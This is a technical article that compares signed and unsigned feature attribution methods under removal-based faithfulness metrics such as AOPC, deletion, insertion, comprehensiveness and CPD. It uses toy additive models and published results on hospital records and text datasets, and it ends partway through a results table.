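# Comparing signed and unsigned attribution methods under ranking-based faithfulness metrics

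## What are signed and unsigned attributions, and how do ranking tests score them?

A feature attribution method explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, or feature, a numerical score for how much it mattered to the prediction. A feature may be a word, a patch of an image or a single reading in a patient's record. The list of scores is the attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for the prediction among the features.

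A clinician may use such a list to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may use one to look for a spurious cue that the model has picked up. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a bank's proposal to pick those reasons with an attribution method.

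Different methods give different attributions for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. Researchers therefore test attributions, and most automatic tests remove features in order of their scores and record how the model's output changes. Some methods produce signed scores, which show whether a feature counts for or against the prediction, while others produce only a strength. A removal test needs a single order in either case, and how it ranks negative scores can determine which method performs best.

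### The explained output, faithfulness and removal

A classifier produces a number for every class, and an attribution explains one of those numbers. Shanklin and colleagues write this number as $s(x)$, where $x$ is the input and a higher value means stronger support for the answer being explained. Usually $s$ is the probability of the predicted class, or its logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability. The class stays fixed throughout a test. If the model classifies an intact photo as a sheep, $s$ remains the sheep score even when removing a few patches makes "cow" the top answer. "For" and "against" are relative to $s$, so the same patch can count for "sheep" in one explanation and against "cow" in another.

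An attribution is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) takes this definition from Jacovi and Goldberg. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "plausibility" for how sensible an explanation looks to a person, and a plausible explanation may have nothing to do with what the model relied on. Nobody has the correct attribution for a real network, so tests usually measure faithfulness indirectly, by removing words. If certain words truly matter, hiding them should hurt the model's performance more than hiding random words does.

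Many models cannot accept an input with parts missing, so each removed part has to be filled with a replacement value. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) overwrites blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask token, a placeholder that many language models are trained with. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) sets deleted pixels to a constant value, but when adding pixels back it starts from a blurred copy of the photo, because a classifier can mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon.

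### What the scores mean

In a signed attribution, a score of −5 means that the feature lowered the explained output, and lowered it more than a feature with −1 did. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, produces scores of this kind. The method starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with the feature) along the way:

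$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, so the pluses and minuses have to balance to the real difference in output.

Other signed methods get there by other routes:

- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, goes through the orders in which features could enter the input and scores each feature by its average effect on the output at the moment it enters.
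- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides random parts of the input many times, fits a simple linear model to the outputs and uses its coefficients as scores.
- DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the features.
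- Leave-one-out removes one feature, records how far the output falls, puts the feature back and goes on to the next.

A minus sign means the same thing in all these methods, but their scores can differ. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients gives scores of 1 and 0, while the Shapley calculation behind SHAP gives ½ and ½. Leave-one-out gives 1 and 1, because setting either input to zero makes the output zero.

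The sign of an attribution depends on the baseline. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its value minus its average, multiplied by its weight. A feature with weight 1 and value 3 therefore scores −1 if its average is 4. With a baseline of zero, the same feature would score +3.

Unsigned attributions leave the direction out. The oldest kind takes the gradient of the output with respect to the colour values of each pixel and reports its norm, that is, its length. Samek and colleagues note that the norm loses the sign. They add that the sign of a gradient would not have been the one a reader wants anyway: it tells which way to change the pixel to raise the score, and that is not the same as whether the pixel, as it stands, is evidence for the class. (With a weight of −2 and a value of −3 the gradient is negative, yet the feature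 adds 6 to the output.)

Learned masks are a newer kind of unsigned attribution. An optimiser adjusts one number per feature until the mask picks out the features that most affect the output. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) class Dynamask, Extrmask and ContraLSP as unsigned in *TIMING*, a paper on time series such as hospital records. But whether a mask is unsigned probably depends on its training goal. A mask trained only to lower the class score would mark the features that support the class and skip those that oppose it.

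Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, keeps only positive values. It weights the network's internal feature maps by their average gradients, sums them, and applies a ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. *Grad-CAM* (2016) justifies the ReLU with an ablation in which removing it raised the localisation error by 15.3%, because negative values tended to mark places where several classes compete. This result is about locating objects in images and does not bear directly on faithfulness. According to *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022), some implementations called Grad-CAM also drop the negative gradients earlier, when they compute the weights.

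It would be natural to sort methods by whether their output contains minus signs, but this goes wrong for RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues. RISE shows the model thousands of randomly masked copies of a photo and scores each pixel by the average class probability over the copies in which that pixel was visible. An average of probabilities cannot be negative. Suppose the overall average is 0.40. A supporting pixel might then score 0.55, an irrelevant one 0.40 and an opposing one 0.30. All three numbers are positive, and yet their order is the signed order, from most supportive to most opposed. What matters for a ranking test is where a strongly opposing feature lands when someone sorts the raw scores from highest to lowest:

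| Type of score | Examples | Place of a strongly opposing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT, leave-one-out | bottom, below the irrelevant features |
| Unsigned | gradient norms, Dynamask, Extrmask, ContraLSP | near the top, among the strong supporters |
| Positive-only | Grad-CAM | tied at zero with the irrelevant features |
| Non-negative average | RISE | bottom, below the irrelevant features |

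### A removal test, step by step

For example, a toy model might score how positive a film review is by starting from 8 and adding a fixed amount for each word: +4 for "superb", +2 for "funny", +1 for "warm" and −5 for "boring". A review with all four words gets $s(x) = 10$. The replacement value is a blank that adds nothing. Because the model only adds, the correct attribution is (+4, +2, +1, −5), and every signed method above should recover it with the blank as its baseline.

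Now remove the words in signed order.

| Words removed | Output | Drop from the start |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0 |
| superb | 6 | 4 |
| superb, funny | 4 | 6 |
| superb, funny, warm | 3 | 7 |
| all four | 8 | 2 |

The common metrics each turn such a run into one number in a different way. Here, $S_k$ denotes the $k$ highest-ranked features, $x^{\setminus S_k}$ the input without them, $x^{S_k}$ the input with only them, and $N$ the number of features.

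The deletion curve plots the output against the share of features removed. Petsiuk and colleagues take the area under it, and a small area is good, since a sharp fall suggests that the removed pixels really were holding the prediction up. With equal weight on every point the area is an average:

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} s(x^{\setminus S_k})$$

For the review this is (10 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 8)/5 = 6.2. (Joining the points with straight lines, as software often does, shifts the value a little.)

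The insertion curve runs the other way. It begins with everything replaced and restores the features from the top of the ranking, and a large area is good:

$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} s(x^{S_k})$$

The toy outputs are 8, 12, 14, 15 and 10, with an average of 11.8.

AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the older metric. Samek and colleagues average the drop from the original output over the first $L$ removals, and then over all the images in a data set:

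$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\right]$$

A higher score is better. The review's score is (0 + 4 + 6 + 7 + 2)/5 = 3.8, which equals the original output of 10 minus the deletion area of 6.2. In practice $L$ is often far smaller than $N$. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 blocks, about 16% of each image, so the lowest-ranked blocks were never removed.

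Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from work on text. DeYoung and colleagues define both for a set of words $R$, called the rationale. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction suffers without these words, and sufficiency tests whether these words alone are enough to support it.

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency, because low sufficiency means that little was lost. DeYoung and colleagues apply the formulas to an attribution by letting $R$ be the top $k$ words, where $k$ is the average length of the rationales that human annotators marked. With $k = 2$, the review has a comprehensiveness of 10 − 4 = 6 and a sufficiency of 10 − 14 = −4. The sufficiency is negative because "superb" and "funny" alone score higher than the full review.

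Since the choice of $k$ is somewhat arbitrary, DeYoung and colleagues also average both measures over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. For comprehensiveness, this is the AOPC formula with coarser steps. Edin and colleagues instead use every possible number of features, and describe sufficiency as removing features starting from the lowest-ranked. This produces the same inputs, because keeping the top two of four words means removing the bottom two.

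### Where the −5 goes

The attribution scores affect these formulas only by determining the sets $S_k$. Edin and colleagues make this explicit by writing AOPC as a function of a model, an input and a permutation of the features. Multiplying every score by a hundred, or changing (+4, +2, +1, −5) to (+4, +3.9, +0.1, −5), preserves the ranking, so every result above stays the same.

Explanation infidelity, one of the faithfulness criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, doesn't require a ranking. It compares the numbers in an attribution with the output changes they predict, so a score of −5 means that the output should rise by 5 when the feature is removed. Ranking tests first require turning the list into an order, and there are two obvious places for −5. It comes last in signed order and first in magnitude order, which sorts by absolute value.

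When the review is run again in magnitude order, "boring" is removed first and the output rises from 10 to 15, then falls to 11, 9 and 8. Both runs end at 8 because all the words are gone, but the AOPC drops from 3.8 to (0 − 5 − 1 + 1 + 2)/5 = −0.6, even though the attribution was exactly right both times. DeYoung and colleagues remark that a negative comprehensiveness would seem counter-intuitive if the removed words were the reason for the prediction, but it makes sense if the removed word was a reason against it.

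Features can reasonably be ranked by signed score to find what supports a prediction, or by magnitude to find what the output depends on. Shanklin and colleagues make the more general point that an attribution does not itself determine how it should be interpreted. People can read it as a forecast of output changes, a ranking by importance, or a way of selecting a set of features.

Papers differ in whether they rank by signed or absolute scores. Samek and colleagues and Edin and colleagues sort from the highest score to the lowest, which is signed order if the scores have signs. Jang and colleagues sort by absolute value in their two metrics, CPD and CPP, which add up the output changes from step to step. Madsen and colleagues complain that papers often omit whether a method's scores are signed or absolute, and that readers can often find out only from the code.

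The problem goes back to the paper that introduced AOPC, in which Samek and colleagues compared three methods on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation is signed, because it passes the output score back through the network in a way that preserves both positive and negative evidence. The gradient norms were unsigned, and deconvolution discards negative evidence during its backward pass. Relevance propagation won on all three collections, which Samek and colleagues credit partly to its separation of positive from negative evidence. They also give other explanations for the gradients' weak results. On one collection the gradients did worse than a random order, and they attribute this to the images being unlike those the classifier had trained on.

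All of that may be true, but the signed ranking put opposing regions at the bottom, beyond the 100 removals, whereas a gradient norm could put an opposing region near the top, where removing it would raise the class score and count against the method. The published curves cannot separate the two effects. When a signed method scores better or worse than an unsigned one on a ranking test, some of the gap may come from where negative scores such as the −5 were ranked, rather than from what the method reveals about the model.

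## Which removal order does each metric reward?

The film-review scorer is an additive model, meaning that removing a word changes the output by a fixed amount regardless of which other words remain. We write $c_i$ for the drop in output when feature $i$ is removed, so "superb" has $c = +4$ and "boring" has $c = -5$. Few real networks are additive, but in an additive model the correct attribution is the list of the $c_i$. If two orderings of that list get different scores, the difference comes from the metric, not from an error in the attribution.

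After $K$ removals the output has dropped by

$$D_K = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_K}) = \sum_{i \in S_K} c_i$$

Some metrics use $D_K$ directly, some use its absolute value, and some sum the absolute values of the individual steps. The best removal order differs among the three.

### Drop in the explained score

Comprehensiveness is $D_K$, a sum of $K$ numbers, so removing the $K$ most positive features maximizes it. Going from $K$ to $K+1$ only adds the next feature on the list, so signed order is best at every $K$.

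AOPC averages these drops, and an order that maximises every drop also maximises their average. The formula shows how much each position counts. The feature removed first contributes to all $L$ drops that follow, the next one to $L-1$ of them, and so on:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{j=1}^{L}(L-j+1)\,c_{(j)}$$

Here $c_{(j)}$ is the effect of the $j$-th feature removed. The weights fall from $L$ to 1, and by the rearrangement inequality, a sum of products like this is largest when both lists are in decreasing order. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, use the inequality to show that signed order gives the smallest deletion area for a linear model whose removed inputs become zero. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, find that the same order is best for any additive model, including those with nonlinear feature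 effects. Insertion and sufficiency also favour signed order, because the features most worth keeping are those with the largest $c_i$.

The $c_i$ depend on the replacement value. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing features with zero gives $c_i = w_i x_i$, and Picard and colleagues show that integrated gradients, leave-one-out and RISE all rank features by this product. They then add random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of zeroing it, which makes the average effect depend only on the weight. They name the plain gradient as the best attribution for this case, but the order seems to be reversed. Positive noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the features with the most negative weights should be disturbed first. With either order, the ranking that was best for zero replacement is no longer best. When they tested over 15 attribution methods on an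 image classifier, the deletion ranking of the methods also changed with the replacement value.

### Where loss of accuracy fits

Many papers report how often the model keeps its answer after removal. Jang and colleagues define accuracy as the share of original predictions that stay the same, and a lower share is better. *Learn to Rank* (2026) tracks an image classifier's top-1 accuracy while removing the most-attributed regions and, separately, the least-attributed ones. For a single input, Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, describe measuring either whether removing the top word flips the decision or what fraction of the words must be removed before it flips.

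For all of these metrics, as for the signed drop, signed order is the best removal order. In a two-class model, the decision flips once the explained score has fallen by more than some margin $m$, that is, when $D_K > m$. Raising the score can never flip the decision. If removing some set of $K$ features flips it, removing the $K$ most positive ones does too.

With more than two classes, the relevant quantity is the margin between the explained class's score and the highest score among the other classes. A patch of wool that supports "sheep" and "goat" equally has a positive $c_i$ for "sheep" but doesn't affect the difference between their scores. The ideal order therefore sorts features by their effect on the margin, which the attribution may not explain.

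Measuring accuracy against the true labels is also a problem when the model has learned a spurious cue. Jang and colleagues point out that removing such a cue can improve accuracy even though the attribution correctly ranked it highly.

### Absolute net change

Other metrics measure $|D_K|$, the size of the net change in either direction. Jang and colleagues give this formula for time series. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masks a series from its most to its least important position and tracks the size of the change in the forecast, which should grow faster than under a random order. Ignoring direction is reasonable in forecasting because a forecast has no predicted class, so it isn't obvious whether a rise or a fall should count in the explanation's favour. Shanklin and colleagues note that anyone extending the signed metrics to regression would have to specify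 which direction counts.

For any $K$ features, the sum of the $c_i$ lies between the sum of the $K$ lowest and the sum of the $K$ highest. Its absolute value is therefore greatest for the $K$ features at one end of the signed ranking. If at least $K$ features have the same sign as that sum, the best set contains only features of that sign, because any feature of the opposite sign would undo part of the change.

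When a metric rewards the absolute change in output, there may be no single ranking that is best for every number of removed features $K$, even in an additive model. For example, if the features' contributions are $c = (+5, +1, -4, -4)$, the best choice for $K = 1$ is to remove the $+5$ feature. For $K = 2$, it is to remove the two $-4$ features, which changes the output by 8, compared with 6 for the two positive features.

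Taking an absolute value does not always lead to cancellation, though. PGI, short for prediction gap on important features, averages the size of the output change after a small disturbance. *OpenXAI* (2022) computes it by adding a little Gaussian noise to the top $k$ features and holding the others constant. For a linear model with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, this works out as

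$$\text{PGI} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_k} w_i^2}$$

The weights enter as squares, so positive and negative weights add up instead of cancelling. The best order therefore sorts by $|w_i|$, which an unsigned gradient provides. Effects can cancel systematically only when each feature moves in a fixed direction, as it does under replacement, but the noise pushes each feature up as often as down.

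### Cumulative change

CPD, from Jang and colleagues, adds up the sizes of the individual steps. In an additive model each step has size $|c_i|$, so the total after $K$ removals is

$$\sum_{i \in S_K} |c_i|$$

Magnitude order maximises this total at every $K$, for the same reason that signed order is best for $D_K$. The order within the first $K$ does not affect the total. If every feature is removed, all orders, including random ones, give the same total. A cumulative metric on an additive model can therefore distinguish between attributions only if removal stops early.

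### Eight features, three orders

Suppose a model has eight features with

$$c = (+5, -5, +4, -4, +1, +1, +1, +1)$$

and an output of 14 on the full input. Three methods each choose four features to remove. One uses the correct attribution in magnitude order, one uses the same attribution in signed order, and one has missed all the strong features and picks the four weak positives.

| Features removed | Output at each step | Net change | Cumulative change |
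|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude order: +5, −5, +4, −4 | 14, 9, 14, 10, 14 | 0 | 18 |
| Weak positives: +1, +1, +1, +1 | 14, 13, 12, 11, 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Signed order: +5, +4, +1, +1 | 14, 9, 5, 4, 3 | 11 | 11 |

Net change ranks signed order first, the weak positives second and magnitude order last. Cumulative change ranks magnitude order first, signed order second and the weak positives last. Magnitude order loses to the weak positives 0 to 4 by net change but beats them 18 to 4 by cumulative change. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

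The disagreement looks worse when compared with chance. Removing four of the eight features at random removes each feature half the time, so the average drop is half of 4, or 2, and the average cumulative change is half of 22, or 11. A correct attribution scores below chance on the signed drop when features are removed in magnitude order, and exactly at chance on cumulative change when they are removed in signed order.

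The result at $K = 4$ also depends on the stopping point. After three removals, magnitude order has a net change of 4 and the weak positives have 3, so magnitude order would rank ahead of them at $K = 3$. AOPC over the four removals gives 7 for signed order, 2 for the weak positives and 1.8 for magnitude order. The 1.8 depends on how the sorting routine breaks the ties in magnitude between $+5$ and $-5$ and between $+4$ and $-4$. If it puts the negative value first in both pairs, the score becomes $-1.8$.

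The accuracy metrics also rank the two orders differently. Suppose the model changes its answer when its output falls below 11. A metric that checks the answer after four removals rewards removing the weak positives, because the answer has changed, whereas under magnitude order the output is back at 14. A metric that counts removals until the first change rewards magnitude order, which takes one removal instead of four.

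### Cancellation and the sign-aligning bias

When features are removed in magnitude order in this example, those with opposite effects offset each other, so the prediction hardly moves even though each feature matters a great deal. Jang and colleagues call this the "cancel out" problem. It leads to what they call a sign-aligning bias, which means a method can score well by choosing features that all push the prediction in the same direction, even if each push is small.

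They illustrate this with two invented attributions. One ranks the points of a time series perfectly, with positive and negative effects mixed near the top. The other ranks them poorly, and its top points all have the same sign. Removing the top 50 points changes the prediction more for the poor ranking, so it scores better on the usual test. The perfect ranking scores better when the changes are added up step by step. The weak positives and magnitude order in the table are a small version of the same comparison.

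The bias also lets a method score higher without any new information about the model. Jang and colleagues observe that applying a ReLU to integrated gradients, much as Grad-CAM does to its maps, can make the old method look state of the art under the existing metrics. In the eight-feature model, the ReLU turns the scores into $(5, 0, 4, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1)$, so the top four are now the features that signed order selects, and the net change goes from 0 to 11. Jang and colleagues summarise the finding in their conference slides as "Aligned IG achieves SOTA", and in the paper they call such a comparison inherently unfair.

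Their diagnosis, which blames the metrics for removing many points simultaneously, needs correction or at least more careful wording. In the additive model, $D_4$ is the same whether the four features are removed together or one at a time. AOPC removes features one at a time and still gives magnitude order a poor score, because it compares every intermediate output with the original one. Positive and negative effects cancel whenever a metric subtracts a later output from the first, regardless of the steps in between.

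Cancellation is sometimes acceptable. Jang and colleagues remark that end users typically want to find the positively contributing features, and for that purpose the score of 11 for signed order is sensible. It is hard to defend giving 4 to a method that missed every strong feature and 0 to one that found them all. A signed method can easily avoid this problem by keeping the signs when sorting. An unsigned method has no signs to sort by, so the signed drop will penalise it if it is good at finding both positive and negative strong features.

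### When features interact

In a real network, the effect of removing a feature depends on which others have already been removed. In "not boring", the word "boring" helps a positive rating while "not" is present and hurts it once "not" is removed. So $c_i$ is no longer a single number, and even its sign can change as features are removed.

Hama and colleagues work out what replaces the additive formula. For a group of features $u$, let $\delta_u$ be the extra drop from removing the whole group, beyond what its members and smaller subgroups already explain. Written in terms of drops, their result for a full run is

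$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} D_k = \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \left(N - \text{last}(u) + 1\right)\delta_u$$

where $\text{last}(u)$ is the position at which the last member of the group goes. An interaction counts only from that point on. A good order therefore completes the groups with a large positive $\delta_u$ early, and for groups with a negative $\delta_u$ it holds back at least one member as long as possible.

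Sorting by SHAP's averaged scores can therefore miss the best order. Hama and colleagues construct an example with three features. Suppose removing them separately lowers the output by 3, 2 and 1, but features 1 and 2 overlap, so removing both lowers it by 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Removing the features in that order gives cumulative drops of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which add up to 11. Removing feature 3 before feature 2 gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which add up to 11.5. They don't consider either measure wrong, because a Shapley value and an area under a curve are defined differently and each is only a proxy for the other.

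A toy model from Edin and colleagues shows a larger gap. Its output is 0.7 if features 1 and 2 are both present, plus 0.3 if features 3 and 4 are both present. By symmetry, the Shapley values are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, so SHAP would remove features 1 and 2 first. But removing feature 1 already eliminates the 0.7, so it is better to remove feature 3 next than feature 2, which would not lower the output any further. The drop in output, averaged over the four removals, is 0.85 for SHAP's order and 0.925 for the best order, which Edin and colleagues found by trying every possibility. If "both" becomes "at least one" in each half of the model, the Shapley values stay the same, but SHAP's order becomes the best one, with an average drop of only 0.6.

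Signed order remains best for some nonlinear models. Hama and colleagues prove this for any increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression, which converts a sum of feature contributions into a probability. Swapping two adjacent features in the order changes the curve at only one point, and an increasing function preserves which of the two values at that point is higher. Removing features from one end of the signed ranking also still maximizes absolute net change.

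Removing features in order of magnitude does not always maximize cumulative change. Suppose a prediction has a probability of 0.88 and two features contribute $-2.5$ and $+2.2$ on the log-odds scale, where contributions add. Magnitude order removes the $-2.5$ feature first, which raises the probability by 0.11. Removing the $+2.2$ feature first would lower it by 0.43.

When there is one ranking that is best for every $K$, a test can at least ask how close a method comes to it. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state a condition for this, which they call monotonicity. Let $T_n^*$ be the best set of $n$ features to keep, meaning the set that best preserves the model's output. The condition is that the best sets are nested:

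$$T_n^* \subset T_{n+1}^*$$

If monotonicity holds, the ranking with the largest area under the insertion curve also selects the best set at every size. Additivity implies monotonicity, but not the reverse. The three-feature example satisfies monotonicity, since the best sets to remove are {1}, then {1, 3}, then all three. The ranking 1, 3, 2 is therefore best at every size, but the Shapley values give a different ranking.

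Redundant features can break the condition. Zhou and Shah mention a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one of the adjectives changes nothing. Suppose a model adds 3 points if the review contains "great" or "superb", and 1 point for "funny". If we remove one word, removing "funny" lowers the score most, by 1. If we remove two, removing "great" and "superb" lowers it most, by 3. Leave-one-out gives "great", "superb" and "funny" scores of 0, 0 and 1, so it wins at $K = 1$. SHAP gives them 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so it wins at $K = 2$. Both attributions are correct by their own definitions, so if a paper reports only one of these values of $K$, that choice determines which method wins.

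AOPC still has a best order in such cases, because it combines all sizes into one number, but finding that order takes a search. $N$ features have $N!$ possible orders, far too many to check for the film-review sentences that Zhou and Shah studied, which average 19 words. They instead used a beam search to look for the order with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The search builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the 100 most promising partial orders. The orders it found averaged 0.740 in comprehensiveness, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of the standard methods, and 0.218 for random scores.

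The search returns an order without signs. Zhou and Shah add the signs afterwards by shifting all the scores by the constant that makes their signs agree best with those from leave-one-out. The shift doesn't change comprehensiveness or sufficiency, so two attributions that rank the words identically would get the same score on each metric, even if a word counts for the prediction in one and against it in the other.

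## How much does keeping the sign change measured scores?

Experimenters can measure the effect of the sign alone by computing one attribution, sorting it once by signed score and once by magnitude, and putting both orders through the same metric. The model and the scores stay the same, so any gap between the two results comes from the order. Madsen and colleagues did this in 2024 with three attribution methods on 16 text datasets, and Jang and colleagues did it in 2025 with integrated gradients on hospital records. The gaps are large, and some are larger than those between competing methods.

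### Hospital records

Jang and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions. Their model, a small recurrent network, reads 32 clinical measurements over 48 hours and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. The test replaces removed readings with zero. In the table, "predictions kept" is the share of predictions that stay the same after masking the top 10% of readings, so lower is better. CPD covers the first 50 removals, and higher is better. (For the signed row it is the same sum, taken in signed order.)

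| Method | Predictions kept | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed order | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Integrated gradients, magnitude order | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

Extrmask and ContraLSP learn masks, while TimeX++ trains a second model that imitates the original and is easier to explain. TIMING is the paper's own variant of integrated gradients. It keeps random stretches of the series at their real values along the path.

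Ranking the same scores by signed value changed 14.5% of the predictions, compared with 2.6% when ranking by magnitude. On CPD, signed order does worse, losing more than a quarter of the total because it leaves the strongest opposing readings until last. The standard errors over five cross-validation runs are 0.021 or less, so noise is unlikely to explain either gap.

The CPD values look small partly because of their unit. The metric adds up the absolute changes in both class probabilities, which are always equal when there are two classes. A CPD of 0.342 therefore means that the predicted probability moved by 0.171 in total over 50 removals.

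On predictions kept, where lower is better, integrated gradients scores 0.855 with one sorting order and 0.974 with the other, so it beats Extrmask's 0.930 only with the first. On CPD, it beats Extrmask with both orders.

A larger comparison on the same data masks the top 20% of readings and also reports comprehensiveness. It ranks integrated gradients attributions only by magnitude. Masking the top 20% lowers the predicted class's probability by an average of 23.4 percentage points for Extrmask and 12.7 for ContraLSP. For integrated gradients, the drop is 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.6, so it could easily be zero. Yet over the first 100 removals, integrated gradients has a CPD of 0.469, compared with 0.281 for Extrmask and 0.028 for ContraLSP.

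Jang and colleagues explain this by saying that the mask methods tend to give opposing features no importance at all. Their sufficiency figures are consistent with this. Keeping only Extrmask's top fifth raises the class probability 8.4 points above its value on the full record, much as "superb" and "funny" alone scored higher than the full film review. The probability rises 7.1 points for ContraLSP and falls 0.4 for integrated gradients. Extrmask's scores have no minus signs, but its top ranks seem to hold mostly supporting readings, which signed order also selects. Integrated gradients, the signed method in this comparison, gives a list that mixes supporting and opposing readings.

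Some of the disagreement between the metrics could also come from how many readings each test removes. Masking 20% of a record removes about 300 of its 1,536 (48 × 32) readings, three times as many as the longer CPD run. This doesn't matter much for Extrmask, which at 10% masking still beats the magnitude order of integrated gradients on predictions kept and still loses to it on CPD, by 0.305 to 0.549. The result for ContraLSP is less clear, because it loses on both metrics at 10% and has an advantage on predictions kept only at 20%.

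Integrated gradients scores higher than Extrmask on CPD in all six real datasets that Jang and colleagues tried, which include activity sensors, brain recordings and the power use of freezers. Its score is about 1.5 to 2.5 times Extrmask's, whether the replacement value is zero or an average. The advantage also holds on MIMIC-III when a convolutional network or a Transformer replaces the recurrent one. The two metrics disagree most with the convolutional network, where ContraLSP leaves only 58% of predictions unchanged at 20% masking, against 90% for integrated gradients, but has a CPD of 0.132 over 50 removals, against 0.925.

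All of these further runs compare different methods, using only one order for each. The only direct evidence that signed order scores worse on cumulative change is one pair of rows, for one method on one dataset.

### Planted features

Hospital records don't show which data points a method should mark as important, so Jang and colleagues also used synthetic series where the correct points are known. In the Switch-Feature series, a hidden state picks one of three features at each time step, and the value of that feature sets the probability of the label. The correct points are the features picked at each step. Precision is the share of the points a method marks that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct points that it marks. The table gives the area under the curve for each as the cutoff for marking a point varies.

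| Method | Precision area | Recall area | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.174 |
| ContraLSP | 0.970 | 0.851 | 0.158 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.433 | 0.196 |

The mask methods recover the planted features better, especially on recall, but score lower on CPD. They don't recover features better on every dataset. On State, a second synthetic dataset, Extrmask has a precision area of 0.557 and a recall area of 0.012, while DeepLIFT reaches 0.926 and 0.359.

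Jang and colleagues conclude that on Switch-Feature the masks match the key rather than explain the model. The figures can also be read another way. If the network learned the planted rule, the key is close to the right attribution, and CPD ranks the wrong method first. If the network learned something else, such as a shortcut through neighbouring time steps, the key is the wrong standard and CPD may be right. Jang and colleagues themselves warn that a model may not attend to the planted points. The key also has no signs, so comparing against it gives a method no credit for getting the direction of an effect right.

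### Sixteen text datasets

Madsen and colleagues ran broader experiments, which also remove a common objection to removal tests, that a model may behave strangely when many words are missing from its input. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model originally trained to fill in masked words, to classify texts. In half of every training batch they masked a random share of the words, from none to all, and left the other half intact. The resulting models do as well on unmasked text as models fine-tuned the usual way, and a statistical test mostly found no sign that the masked inputs were outside the range of inputs the models had been trained to handle.

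The test goes in steps of 10%:

1. Compute the attribution and mask the top 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. Compute a new attribution for the masked text and mask the next 10%.
3. Continue until every token is masked, recording the model's accuracy or a similar performance measure at each step.

They recompute the attribution because texts are redundant, so masking "great" can make "superb" decisive.

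The final score compares the run with one that masks tokens at random. Let $\bar p$ be the average performance over the run, $\bar b$ the same average for random masking, and $b_{\text{end}}$ the performance once every token is masked. The score, which is called the relative area between curves, is then

$$\text{Relative area} = \frac{\bar b - \bar p}{\bar b - b_{\text{end}}}$$

A score of 0% means the ranking is no better than random, and 100% was meant to be the maximum, for a ranking that immediately reduces the model to its fully masked performance. The next table shows the scores in per cent, averaged over five training seeds, for SST2 (sentence sentiment) and bAbI-2 (questions about short artificial stories).

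| Method | SST2, signed | SST2, magnitude | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 171.3 | 54.9 | 136.0 | 96.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 105.6 | 45.3 | 136.3 | 98.3 |
| Input times gradient | −12.2 | 23.5 | 65.7 | 92.0 |
| Gradient norm | – | 40.4 | – | 96.3 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

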